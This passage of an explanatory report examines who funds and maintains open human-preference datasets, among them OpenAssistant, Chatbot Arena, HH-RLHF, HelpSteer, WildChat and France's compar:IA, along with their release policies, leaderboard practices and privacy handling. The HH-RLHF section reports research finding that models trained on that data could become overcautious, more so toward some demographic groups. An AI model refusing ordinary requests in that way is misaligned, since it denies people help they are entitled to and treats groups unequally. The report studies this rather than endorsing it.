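People outside the project copied the data, but this did not lead to upkeep of the original. Köpf and colleagues acknowledged that unsafe messages might remain, and hoped that openness would let people filter the data in public until it met the highest standards. People did filter it, but in their own versions. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone, including companies, use and change the data without having to share their improvements. In October 2025, the data files on OpenAssistant's *oasst2* page had not changed for almost two years. The page's history contains only 11 changes, made by three people. The last change added a section on visualising the data to the description.

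The code is in a similar state. Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to the repository in August 2024 and 291 open issues in March 2025. At the end of October 2026 the repository had about 37,400 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and had gained 11 in a week with no changes to the code. The entry on how to contribute in LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions* says only that the project has concluded. In January 2026 another page of the documentation still had an invitation to try the current best model, just below a notice that the project was over.

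### A finished dataset and an unfinished plan

The organisers had good reason to call the project complete. They had set out to collect more than 50,000 prompts with answers, and the first release contained 69,614 assistant messages. In *OpenAssistant* (2023), an episode of the Super Data Science Podcast, Kilcher called the data the project's main success, since by then anyone could train a model. Almost no open data of this kind existed when ChatGPT appeared. Volunteers filled much of that gap in a few months, which suggests that a dataset with a clear end can be a sensible project for them.

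But the project did not keep up the cycle it had originally planned. Nobody adds rankings of newer models' answers or corrects the official copy, so the feedback data does not stay current. Kilcher conceded in the same interview that interest had waned and people had moved on. Contributions began falling long before the closing announcement, so the organisers' decision to stop cannot have caused the decline. Many volunteers probably regarded the April release as the end of the job, which may explain it.

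The evidence suggests that the dataset was finished but the organisation behind it was unsustainable. Open licences protected the data but did little to keep the organisation running. The code, the data and an invitation to take over were all public, but nobody seems to have come forward. Free-riding is a likely reason, since a successor would have had to handle moderation and pay the server bills.

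Soumith Chintala, an engineer at Meta, proposed a different design on Latent Space. Programs in which people already use open models would include a feedback button and send the results to one shared store. Chintala guessed that less than 1% of open-model use produced feedback that reached the models' developers. The buttons would reach more typical users and would not depend on enthusiasm for a special website. Somebody would still have to pay for the store, persuade the programs' makers to join, and filter out spam, so the design would save labellers more effort than it would save maintainers.

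OpenAssistant is strong evidence that many people will give feedback for free, at least for a few months when a new technology excites them. It is much weaker evidence that volunteers always stop contributing. Mozilla's Common Voice, which collects speech recordings, has kept volunteers contributing through many releases. OpenAssistant also began when excitement was unusually high, ran a costly chatbot alongside the dataset, and depended on founders with other jobs. Nobody tried running it with even two or three paid staff, so there is no way to tell whether they would have kept the volunteers.

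## Chatbot Arena: a university project that became a company

Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare AI models by voting on their answers. Students and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in spring 2023, while OpenAssistant's volunteers were at their busiest. Its users are also unpaid, but it has never stopped collecting votes. It became a company called LMArena in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Votes now come in far faster than they did at Berkeley, and the public can download a much smaller share of them.

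### Free answers in exchange for blind votes

A visitor types a question, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can pick one answer, call a tie or say that both are bad, and the site names the models only after the vote. The option to reject both answers makes Arena's records more informative than HH-RLHF, which lacked it.

In a 2025 introduction for new users, LMArena attributed the quality of its votes to "intrinsic motivation", since voters are not paid. But they do get free use of leading commercial models, and sometimes of models not yet available elsewhere. They come with their own questions and vote along the way, whereas OpenAssistant's volunteers had to visit a special site to do set tasks. This is probably the main reason Arena has not run out of contributors. By June 2026 the site had hosted more than 700 million conversations and collected 82 million votes,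 according to its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. That is about one vote for every nine conversations, a far higher rate than Chintala's guess for open models.

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also turns a reward model's scores into predicted choices, though Arena uses a different scale. A model that leads its opponent by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

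The site adds new models as companies release them and removes old ones, so the votes are always about answers from fairly recent models. A company that enters an unreleased model gets people's judgments of that model's own answers. Developers otherwise buy this kind of on-policy data from vendors.

### From gifts to revenue

In its first three months the site collected about 53,000 votes on 22 models, from some 19,000 IP addresses. LMSYS, the research group that ran it, published 33,000 of the conversations with their votes in July 2023 and planned to release more after review. By the following year it had more than 800,000 votes (LMSYS, 2024). The project ran entirely on donated money, cloud computing and model access, given with "no strings attached". A handful of doctoral students and undergraduates did the work, "day and night", as LMArena later described it. OpenAssistant had relied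 on similar support until it closed.

Arena's founders started a company instead. In May 2025 LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which invests the University of California's money. The company promised that the site would stay open to everyone and that "commercial sustainability should never come at the cost of community trust". In the same announcement, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed, another investor, described what Arena was building as "one of the most valuable data assets in AI".

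The company launched its first paid service on 16 September 2025, according to the dates on its news page (Arena, 2026). Model developers and other businesses pay for detailed analysis of how models do with Arena's users. In January 2026 the company raised another $150 million, and Reuters reported that its valuation had tripled to $1.7 billion in about eight months. Its annualised revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) was about $30 million then and passed $100 million in June. Arena raised a further $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) on the investment news site HedgeCo.Net.

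Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that customers pay for what they use and that Angelopoulos has acknowledged that this revenue is not recurring. Sacra, which researches private companies, notes that Arena's growth therefore depends on how actively laboratories test and release models. Arena also has a reason to please the laboratories it ranks, because they are its largest customers.

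### What Arena promised to publish

Arena's promises about open data have changed twice since 2024. In May 2024, LMSYS promised to publish 20% of its votes periodically, with the prompts, answers and model names. It held back the rest so that developers could not tune their models to the test. In the 2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised "100% of the arena vote data used for the public leaderboard" from 1 July 2025. By 30 April 2026, the wording in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) was "a fraction of the data collected from the platform".

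| Policy | Votes for the public | Prompts and answers for the public | Data for model companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May 2024** | 20% of all votes | Included with those votes | Early access to data that the public would get later |
| **2025** | All votes behind the public leaderboard, from July | Possibly a portion, if users consent | Data that includes their own model's answers |
| **April 2026** | A "fraction" of all data | No separate promise | Conversations from tests of their unreleased models |

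The 2025 promise covered only which two models were compared and which won, and it excluded votes on models that never reached the leaderboard. But anyone could have checked whether the company kept it by comparing the number of published votes with the number on the leaderboard. A promise of "a fraction", by contrast, is almost impossible to break. In 2025 the company said the purpose was to let outsiders reproduce the leaderboard, and it still maintains that anyone can audit the rankings with public data. A sample is enough to test the method, but not to recompute the actual scores or detect missing votes.

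The terms for companies changed too. In 2024, a model developer could see some data early, on the understanding that the public would receive it in a later release. LMArena dropped that guarantee in 2025. Under Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company shares conversations with developers "to help them improve their models" without committing to publish them.

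The software has become less open as well. In 2024 all of the site's code was public, so anyone could run a copy, and the French state used it to build its own platform, compar:IA. In *Arena-Rank* (December 2025), LMArena admitted that nobody had maintained the public code since the project became a company. It then published a new open package, but this only calculates the rankings.

### How much of the data is public

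A company can publish more than its policy promises, so the releases matter more than the policy. Arena's largest recent release came in July 2025, when LMArena (2025) published about 140,000 text comparisons from the previous three months. Each record includes both answers, the earlier conversation, the vote and the names of the models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists the dataset's licence, which allows any use with attribution. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller set of more than 24,000 comparisons, covering models that search the web.

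Such data is useful for more than training. LMArena used it to show that about 30% of votes came from follow-up questions. When a user asks a follow-up, the site gives two new models the answer that won the previous round. Counting these votes lowered the scores of all of Google's Gemini models. Outsiders need the records to argue about whether the leaderboard should count these votes.

In April 2026 Arena released the complete history of its leaderboards. It contains scores for hundreds of models over nearly three years, but no individual votes. None of the research posts that Arena (2026) published between January and mid-November announces a new set of votes, though one could have appeared elsewhere. The company's example for its ranking package still used the comparisons from July 2025.

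Arena does not publish the share of its votes that is open, but a rough estimate is possible. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study critical of Arena, lists about 100,000 public comparisons with conversations and 1.9 million public votes without them. The table adds the other known releases and assumes that the 1.9 million include the votes published with conversations before 2025.

| Date | Votes collected | Public, with conversations | Public in any form |
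|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2023** | 53,000 | 33,000 (62%) | 33,000 (62%) |
| **April 2025** | just over 3 million | about 133,000 (4%) | about 1.9 million (63%) |
| **June 2026** | 82 million | about 300,000 (0.4%) | about 2.1 million (2.5%) |

The count leaves out some smaller sets, but even if the number of comparisons with conversations were doubled, their share would still be below 1%. LMArena also reported a large gap in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026), with 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 openly published comparisons, about 0.3% as many.

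The number of open comparisons grew, and 300,000 is a substantial dataset, but the open share fell because collection grew much faster. Many of the new votes concern images, video and unreleased models, which the 2025 promise either excluded or did not clearly cover. Even so, the company does not appear to have kept that promise. By June 2026 the public ranking of image generators alone drew on 5.4 million votes, according to Arena's leaderboard page (2026), more than twice the total of all known public votes.

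Privacy is a good reason to hold back conversations. Arena's *FAQ* mentions it, along with unspecified "methodological reasons". Neither applies to a bare list of which model beat which. Such a list contains no personal information and gives developers little to train on, so publishing it would do the company little harm and would allow a full audit.

Arena makes good use of the unpublished data. In October 2026 it described training image generators on 5 million of its votes, and one of them rose to second place on Arena's own live leaderboard. Outside researchers could not have repeated the experiment because they have far fewer votes. At Meta's estimated price of a little under $6 each, all 82 million votes would have cost Arena more than $450 million. A casual vote is worth less than a trained worker's judgment, but the comparison gives an idea of how much unpaid work the site has gathered.

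### Who receives the rest

Model companies receive much of the Arena data that is not released to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) estimated each company's share of Arena's data, using about 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

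When a company's model takes part in a comparison, the user's prompt normally goes to the company's own servers, so the company can collect every prompt its models answer. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers has to use the public releases or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20%. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from its share of the comparisons. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. These figures estimate how much data each company could have collected, but do not show whether it stored that data or trained on it.

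Part of the imbalance came from how often the site showed each model. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. LMArena explained that it favours new and highly rated models because users want to try the best ones, which is a fair reason for a website that has to keep its visitors. But Singh and colleagues also found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired.

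Private testing added to the imbalance. Companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, look at the results and publish only the one they liked best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from any university. Each extra version also brings in data. When the researchers entered three versions of their own instead of one, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

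Choosing the best of several results raises the score even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 17-point gap was luck, within the margin of error of roughly 20 points. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the highest-scoring copy would on average score about 20 points too high. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

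To measure how much the data helps, the researchers trained models on the same number of examples but varied the share that came from Arena. The model trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, an automatic test whose questions come from Arena's users, while the model trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The data helped little on other tasks. The experiment shows that training on Arena's conversations makes a model much better at pleasing Arena's voters, which gives companies a strong reason to want them. It is much weaker evidence that the data makes a model better for everyone else.

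LMArena disputed the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the correct figure was 40.9% because the study had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Most of this disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues report open-weight and fully open-source models separately, and their two figures add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. The company also said that the researchers were working with it to amend their claims. The later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* no longer names the companies in its abstract, but keeps the estimates for the top two and the count of 27 private versions.

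The company has since fixed some of the faults. It now publishes a list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods. If a model collected its votes before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which should remove most of the luck. But developers can still test multiple versions of a model, with no fixed limit, and keep the results private. Arena guarantees only that 20% of comparisons will be between public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one. Users who vote in those comparisons are mainly testing a product for its developer.

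### The case for releasing everything

Singh and colleagues wanted to limit how many private versions a company could test, for example to three at a time. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, thought this would not be enough, because companies that already had large amounts of data would keep their lead and could buy more elsewhere. He proposed that Arena publish all of its data. Every developer could then train on the same votes, and researchers would get a very scarce kind of data. Any extra data a rich laboratory bought would add little to such a large collection.

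One worry about this plan is that everyone would tune their models to Arena's voters. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts this because laboratories with access already do it, and he thinks the extra pressure would force people to consider how much a high rank means. Arena claims that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so old conversations should not reveal many of the next month's questions. This weakens the 2024 argument for withholding 80% of the data.

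The harder objections concern privacy and money. Automatic filters miss some personal details, and with hundreds of millions of conversations, even a low miss rate would expose many people. A full release would also let Arena's customers learn about their rivals' models from the public files instead of paying for an analysis. Dominguez-Olmedo does not address either problem.

Publishing with a delay would meet most of the second objection. Laboratories pay Arena to learn how people react to a model before they release it, and judging by the tests on Meta's social chatbot, that information loses its value within weeks. Six-month-old votes would be worth much less to a paying laboratory, but a university or a small company could still use the prompts and train an early-stage model on the answers. Arena could publish all bare votes immediately and a carefully checked sample of conversations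 twice a year. It did something similar in July 2025, when some of the conversations it published were only days old, and its revenue then grew very quickly.

### Capture and survival

The company now decides who can see the votes, what the site tests and which data becomes public. That fits the definition of corporate capture, although it was the founders, not outsiders, who turned the project into a company. The voters, who supplied the data, had no say. A similar sale of contributors' work caused a conflict at the programming site Stack Overflow. Arena's users may mind less, since most of them came for free answers and still get them. They also still get the leaderboard, which is a public good, but the votes behind it have become more like a club good, available to companies that enter models and researchers Arena chooses to work with.

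Arena has, however, kept its feedback data current for more than three years, while OpenAssistant did so for less than one. Gifts and student labour probably could not have supported the collection of tens of millions of votes on the newest commercial models. Singh and colleagues criticise Arena but acknowledge how much time its organisers had to give to it. If the project had stayed at Berkeley, it might well have been smaller or not survived.

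A large audience is not enough to keep such a site running either. Yupp, a rival that rewarded people for comparing models' answers, closed in March 2026 despite having about 1.3 million users. More users mean more answers to pay for, so such a site needs either customers for its data or a sponsor.

Arena needed revenue to survive, but it did not need to abandon its promise to publish bare votes. It made that promise after raising $100 million and replaced it with a vaguer one while its income was growing fast, so a lack of money cannot explain the change. The company was not bound by its founders' good intentions or by a policy it could rewrite at any time. UC Investments helped lead the funding rounds of May 2025 and January 2026, so it was well placed to ask for a firmer commitment, and a public university has an obvious interest in open research data. A clause in the investment contract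 could have required regular releases even if the company later changed its policy.

If Arena closes or is sold, the public will keep the roughly 2 million votes already released, and the company's creditors or new owner will decide what happens to the other 80 million.

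## HelpSteer, WildChat and HH-RLHF: datasets paid for by one sponsor

Arena's data came from the public before a company took control of it. With most open alignment datasets, a single organisation pays for the work, writes the instructions and decides what to publish from the start. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares nine general-purpose preference datasets, of which only OpenAssistant's came from volunteers. The chip maker NVIDIA, which employs the researchers, paid for three of the nine. On the paper's list, which is a selection, those three are the only datasets newer than OpenAssistant's that rely on human judgments alone.

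The table gives the release history of four sponsored projects. The MIT, CC BY and ODC-By licences all allow commercial use and require little more than credit.

| Release | Date | Contents | Contributors | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH-RLHF** (Anthropic) | April 2022, harmlessness part later | About 162,000 comparisons | Paid crowdworkers, mostly in the US | MIT |
| **HelpSteer** (NVIDIA) | November 2023 | 37,120 rated answers | Paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 |
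| **HelpSteer2** | June 2024 | 10,679 prompts with two rated answers each | Paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 |
| **HelpSteer2-Preference** | October 2024 | 9,125 comparisons | Paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 |
| **HelpSteer3-Preference** | March 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Over 6,400 paid annotators | CC BY 4.0 |
| **WildChat** (Ai2) | May 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | Chatbot users at 204,736 IP addresses | ImpACT, later ODC-By |
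| **WildChat-4.8M** | Data to July 2025 | More than 3 million conversations | Chatbot users at over 1.8 million IP addresses | ODC-By |
| **Community Alignment** (Meta) | 2025 | 233,319 comparisons | Annotators in five countries | Described by Meta as open-source |

### HH-RLHF after its release

Anthropic published the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF with its paper in April 2022 and added the harmlessness comparisons later, as Bai and colleagues had promised. It seems not to have added comparisons or corrected labels since. The outside researchers who audited the dataset in 2024 and 2026 were still using the original version.

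In the last five weeks of collecting HH-RLHF, Anthropic retrained its models about once a week so that workers were always judging recent answers. Workers clearly preferred the resulting models. But Anthropic released the dataset as a fixed file, and in 2025 Wang and colleagues attributed its low quality partly to the weak models that had generated its answers.

Bai and colleagues also knew of a flaw in how they collected the harmlessness conversations. Each conversation continued from the answer the worker picked as more harmful, so conversations tended to get worse. The researchers believed this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to continue from the less harmful answer and planned to fix the problem in future work. Any better conversations Anthropic may have collected do not appear to have reached the public dataset.

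Chehbouni and colleagues found that workers had no definition of harm to follow, so some tried to provoke the model with a question about alphabet soup and others with questions about violent crime. The records do not distinguish between mild and severe cases. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness part than in the helpfulness part. Models that the researchers trained on the data could become overcautious, and more so about some demographic groups than others. An open licence allowed outsiders to find these problems and publish repaired copies. *Elephant in the Room*, for instance, describes removing about 3,600 training pairs. But only Anthropic can change the version most people download.

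Bai and colleagues released HH-RLHF hoping that publishing such data would become standard practice among safety researchers. Anthropic needed the comparisons for its own experiments, so publishing them cost little extra. Releasing newer data would probably hurt the company more, because competitors would see what it now asks its annotators to reward.

### Four HelpSteer releases in sixteen months

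NVIDIA has renewed its data more often than any other sponsor here. It began collecting data because OpenAssistant's dataset, which it wanted to use with its own training method, SteerLM, had few examples of tasks such as summarising and rewriting (*HelpSteer*, 2023). It paid annotators to rate answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) kept these five ratings. This time each prompt had two answers, as *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes, so developers could also compare the answers. Four months later NVIDIA added direct preferences, and in March 2025 it published a much larger dataset that also covered science, programming and 13 languages besides English.

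For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had 17 models write new answers, two per prompt. The data companies Scale AI and Translated supplied the annotators. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, with no zero, and explained their scores in a sentence or two. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to each other. For example, if four annotators gave 2, 2, 3 and −1, it dropped the −1 and rounded the average of the rest to 2. It discarded the pair if those three scores were more than two points apart.

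The new data improved reward models less than the paper's main results suggest. Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on different datasets. With HelpSteer2-Preference, it scored 77.3% on one test of reward models and 68.6% on another. With all of HelpSteer3-Preference, it scored 78.5% and 68.9%. The main results, 82.4% and 73.7%, come from two separate models, one trained only on the multilingual part and the other on everything else. The larger gain was in language coverage, since OpenAssistant's had been the only multilingual dataset of the nine.

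NVIDIA never announced a schedule for renewing HelpSteer. The answers are now more than two years old, since they came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. Lambert, writing in 2026, still names HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference as the largest recent human preference datasets and mentions no successor, so the renewals may have stopped.

### Why a chip maker would pay

Wang and colleagues say that open human preference data supports more transparent alignment research, and that researchers need data they can also use commercially. NVIDIA also has its own use for the data, since it trains reward models and chatbots.

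NVIDIA may also have released the data to increase demand for its chips, though this is an inference and the paper does not mention it. Most developers train their models on NVIDIA chips, and free data makes training cheaper, which encourages more of it. NVIDIA's care over commercial rights fits this explanation. It avoided GPT-4 as a judge, partly because OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of the results. It also replaced ChatGPT's side of the conversations with answers from other models, and signed a contract with the French company Mistral for permission to publish the output of two of its models. A volunteer project would have struggled to negotiate such a contract. But NVIDIA would have needed the same rights to use the data in its own products, so the evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more.

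The cost was modest for a company of NVIDIA's size. Three judgments for each of 40,476 items come to about 121,000 judgments, which would cost roughly $700,000 at the price Meta is thought to have paid, though specialists cost more. NVIDIA therefore resembles the large member of a privileged group, which pays the full cost of a shared good because its own gain exceeds that cost. It would have less reason to pay if its customers switched to AI feedback, even if smaller users still needed human judgments.

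NVIDIA also decided which judgments to leave out. Annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and anything unsafe. Its disagreement rule removed items on which they differed strongly, because Wang and colleagues took strong disagreement as a sign that a question was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. Americans did about 57% of the work on the general questions, and people in Britain and Canada did most of the rest. These choices are defensible for a dataset about ordinary helpfulness, and NVIDIA deserves credit for publishing its guidelines and a breakdown of annotators by country. But outsiders had no part in the choices. People who want feedback on medical questions, or feedback from annotators in Nigeria, can only ask the company for it or collect it themselves.

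### Meta's attempt to record different values

Meta built a dataset about the disagreement that NVIDIA filtered out. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If a model writes only secular replies, annotators can't express a preference for a religious one, no matter how many annotators a developer hires.

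To find out how common this problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a representative sample in each country. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and, for each, chose among four answers, three of which the team had written or edited to reflect different values. The team then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country, but nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's preferences.

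Using many models did not help much, because they all leaned the same way. Asking one model for four answers at once that "represent diverse values" did help. With that instruction, a set of four answers included one reflecting traditional values 60% of the time on average, compared with 15% under the usual method.

Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so users can see how opinion divides. This makes the dataset much better suited than HelpSteer to contested questions. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of cases, and these explanations may keep some of their value when the answers go out of date.

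The dataset does more to represent people's varied values than to give those people a say in how it is made. Of the paper's 15 authors, 14 list a post at Meta, some in its policy and governance teams. They chose the countries, the survey prompts and the two dimensions of values on which they tested the method. The annotators could say which answer they preferred, but they had no say in the questions or in whether Meta would run another round. No second round appears to have followed. Meta has users across the world, so it has its own reasons to study their preferences, but it can act on later findings without publishing them.

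### WildChat: free chat in exchange for logs

WildChat contains conversations but no judgments of the answers. Developers use it as example data and as a source of realistic prompts. NVIDIA took HelpSteer3's general and science prompts from it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, built WildChat with colleagues at Cornell and the University of Southern California.

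Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free chatbots in exchange for users' conversations. In April 2023 they put two chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Users did not need an account, but they had to agree twice that the team could collect and publish what they wrote. The team automatically removed names, phone numbers and similar details and replaced IP addresses with codes. After about a year it had over a million conversations in 68 languages. As on Arena, people came for a service they wanted, so the team did not have to recruit volunteers or pay annotators.

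WildChat's sponsor had to pay OpenAI for the chatbots' answers, and the GPT-4 chatbot was offline from July to October 2023 "for budgetary reasons". The researchers still planned to keep the services running and update the dataset, and they did so, with WildChat-4.8M extending to the end of July 2025.

The later data needs more checking than it seems to have had. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations and new addresses near the end of the period. Much of this activity did not look like real conversation, so the study excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, the last eleven months of the update. A free chatbot that needs no account is easy for automated programs to use, and a sponsor that keeps one open must also pay people to monitor the traffic.

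### How secure Ai2's money is

Ai2 now has less money to spend at its own discretion, though it is not about to run out. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the institute in 2014, and first his company and then his estate supported it. Most of its support now comes from the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under instructions Allen left. In March 2026 GeekWire reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the fund was replacing its general yearly grant with money for specific proposals. These people expected the fund to favour practical applications over open general-purpose models. The fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its strategy.

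Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left that month. The chair of its board told GeekWire that programmes for 2026 were fully funded, but that very large-scale work on models was "really hard" for a non-profit. GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former staff had joined Microsoft, including the core of the team behind OLMo, Ai2's family of open language models. Lambert also left in 2026. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he recalls that after the third OLMo model he never got another big project started in post-training, the stage that uses feedback data.

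New funding is tied to specific tasks. The US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA are providing $152 million over five years for open models for scientific research. Jon Peddie Research attributes $77 million of this to NVIDIA, partly as equipment. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google to turn AI weather model* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and a further $1.8 million in cloud credits for a climate model. Neither grant is for chatbot logs or human feedback. Ai2 could include WildChat in a proposal, but funders usually prefer a new tool to another year of cleaning an old dataset.

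NVIDIA's contribution also makes two of the main sources of open data less independent than they look. The company pays for HelpSteer and now supports the institute whose prompts HelpSteer uses, so both could suffer at once if it lost interest in open models.

### Why no open model has the whole record

Although much data is available, Lambert observes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because OpenAssistant published models, rankings and methods in 2023, but it is a fair description of current models. Each sponsor has released a different part of the process. Anthropic published comparisons but not the models it trained on them. NVIDIA published its comparisons and guidelines, but it used them to improve Llama 3.3, which Meta had already trained with private feedback.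 Ai2 releases the training data for its models, so if Lambert is right, those models were not trained on a full set of human preferences.

It is hard to tell what human feedback contributes to a finished model when the instructions, the labels or information about the annotators is private. A researcher who finds that a chatbot avoids a topic, for example, can't trace that behavior to an instruction, a group of annotators or a batch of labels.

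Having a single sponsor also affects upkeep, because an organisation that wanted to take over a dataset would need to know how the sponsor instructed its annotators, checked their work and chose what to discard. NVIDIA has published enough of this about HelpSteer for someone else to collect a compatible new round of data, and the dataset's licence permits that.

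## compar:IA: a preference dataset run by the French state

Musgrave and Samuelson could look to the state to pay for public goods, and the French state does pay for a preference dataset. compar:IA ("IA" is French for AI) is a free public website where people compare the answers of different AI models. It opened in October 2024, after a small team in the administration asked how to make French training data easier to obtain without breaching copyright. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, who work on the service, note in *compar:IA* (2026) that French made up only 0.16% of the data used to train Llama 2.

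### From a question to a vote

Visitors don't need an account. They tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their conversation and type a question. The site suggests questions, but fewer than 6% of the questions asked come from these suggestions. Two unnamed models answer side by side, and visitors can continue the conversation for as long as they like, react to individual answers and vote for the model they preferred overall. The site then names the models, describes them and estimates how much energy the answers used. The original code came from Chatbot Arena, and the team has since rebuilt much of it.

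The reactions give information about individual answers, whereas an Arena-style vote on a long conversation does not show which answer decided it. The French Ministry of Culture also invites visitors to judge the models on criteria such as relevance and usefulness.

The energy estimates come from EcoLogits, an open-source tool, and are based on the model's size, the servers' location and the answer's length. Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so the team has to estimate it. The results are also easy to misread. In DataEthics.eu's *Are you all for European Values, Chose a European AI Service*, a user of the Danish version reports that one comparison produced 12 tonnes of CO2 from one model and 16 from the other. A single exchange could not plausibly emit that much, so the user probably misunderstood the display. Such misreadings matter because teaching the public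 about AI is one of the service's two official aims, alongside collecting data.

### How much data there is

By 7 February 2026 the site had received more than 300,000 visitors and over 600,000 prompts, about 89% of them in French. It offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary.

The number of votes is less certain. Termignon and colleagues give it as more than 250,000, but one passage uses the same figure for votes and reactions together. An undated counter on the website shows 226,277 votes and a goal of 300,000. The published files suggest that the 250,000 includes reactions. The French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA* lists about 149,000 votes and 93,000 reactions, and their total of 242,000 is close to what would remain of 250,000 after privacy screening. The number of votes on whole conversations is therefore probably nearer 150,000 than 250,000. That is still more than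 three times the number of comparisons in NVIDIA's largest HelpSteer release, although trained annotators made those.

The files also contain about 410,000 conversations, roughly three for every vote, compared with nine for every vote on Arena. The team adds data continuously, and since November 2025 it has published a ranking of models, updated weekly. Outsiders can check this ranking against the published votes, which is no longer possible with Arena's ranking.

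### A start-up inside the administration

compar:IA is what the French government calls a state start-up, a small team of officials and contractors that develops a digital service with a good deal of independence. The Ministry of Culture runs and funds it jointly with DINUM, the government's central digital directorate.

At first the team relied on free computing credits from Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French cloud companies Scaleway and OVH, much as OpenAssistant and the early Chatbot Arena had depended on similar donations. The team concluded that this would not be stable in the long run, and now pays for the models' answers by length, mostly through intermediaries that sell access to many models. A donor can no longer stop the service by withdrawing support, but each question a visitor asks now adds two answers to the bill.

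Use in schools could raise that bill quickly. PIX, a national platform where people learn and certify digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and the team expected more than 1.5 million students to use it there in 2026. If each student asked one question, that would be more than twice as many prompts as the site received in its first sixteen months. The team also designed a workshop called Les Duels de l'IA ("AI duels"), and more than 1,400 people have registered for the materials to run it. The Académie de Paris, the capital's education authority, recommends the site to teachers.

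Schools bring compar:IA a new group of students every autumn, whether or not chatbots are in the news. OpenAssistant never found such a regular source of new contributors. But these students may vote differently from people who visit out of curiosity. Their votes are also not spontaneous when a teacher sets the exercise, although Termignon and colleagues argue that the lack of rewards makes the data reflect "spontaneous public engagement".

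### A government that collects prompts

Before publication, a language model checks each conversation for personal or sensitive information. If it finds any, the team leaves out the whole conversation, along with its votes and reactions. This removes about 5% of conversations. WildChat's team removed only the names and other personal details, but compar:IA's team considers this too risky for now, because a filter can miss a detail and the remaining text may still identify someone.

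If the filter missed one conversation in a thousand, about 400 conversations with personal details would now be public. Anyone can report one through an online form, and the maintainers then remove it by hand. The team also keeps the raw data on Hugging Face, where researchers have to request access.

No public dispute seems to have arisen over the French government recording what people ask chatbots on compar:IA, even though some of the questions concern politics or health. The site does not ask for names or email addresses and keeps only short-term session identifiers. Most of the data the state collects is also public. The Académie de Paris warns users not to put personal data in their prompts.

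The use of the site in schools deserves more attention, because the consent box means less when a teacher has told the class to use the site. A pupil who refuses can't do the exercise. Letting pupils use the site without contributing to the dataset would fix this and take little work, and the team would do well to offer that option before a parent complains.

### What the open licence leaves out

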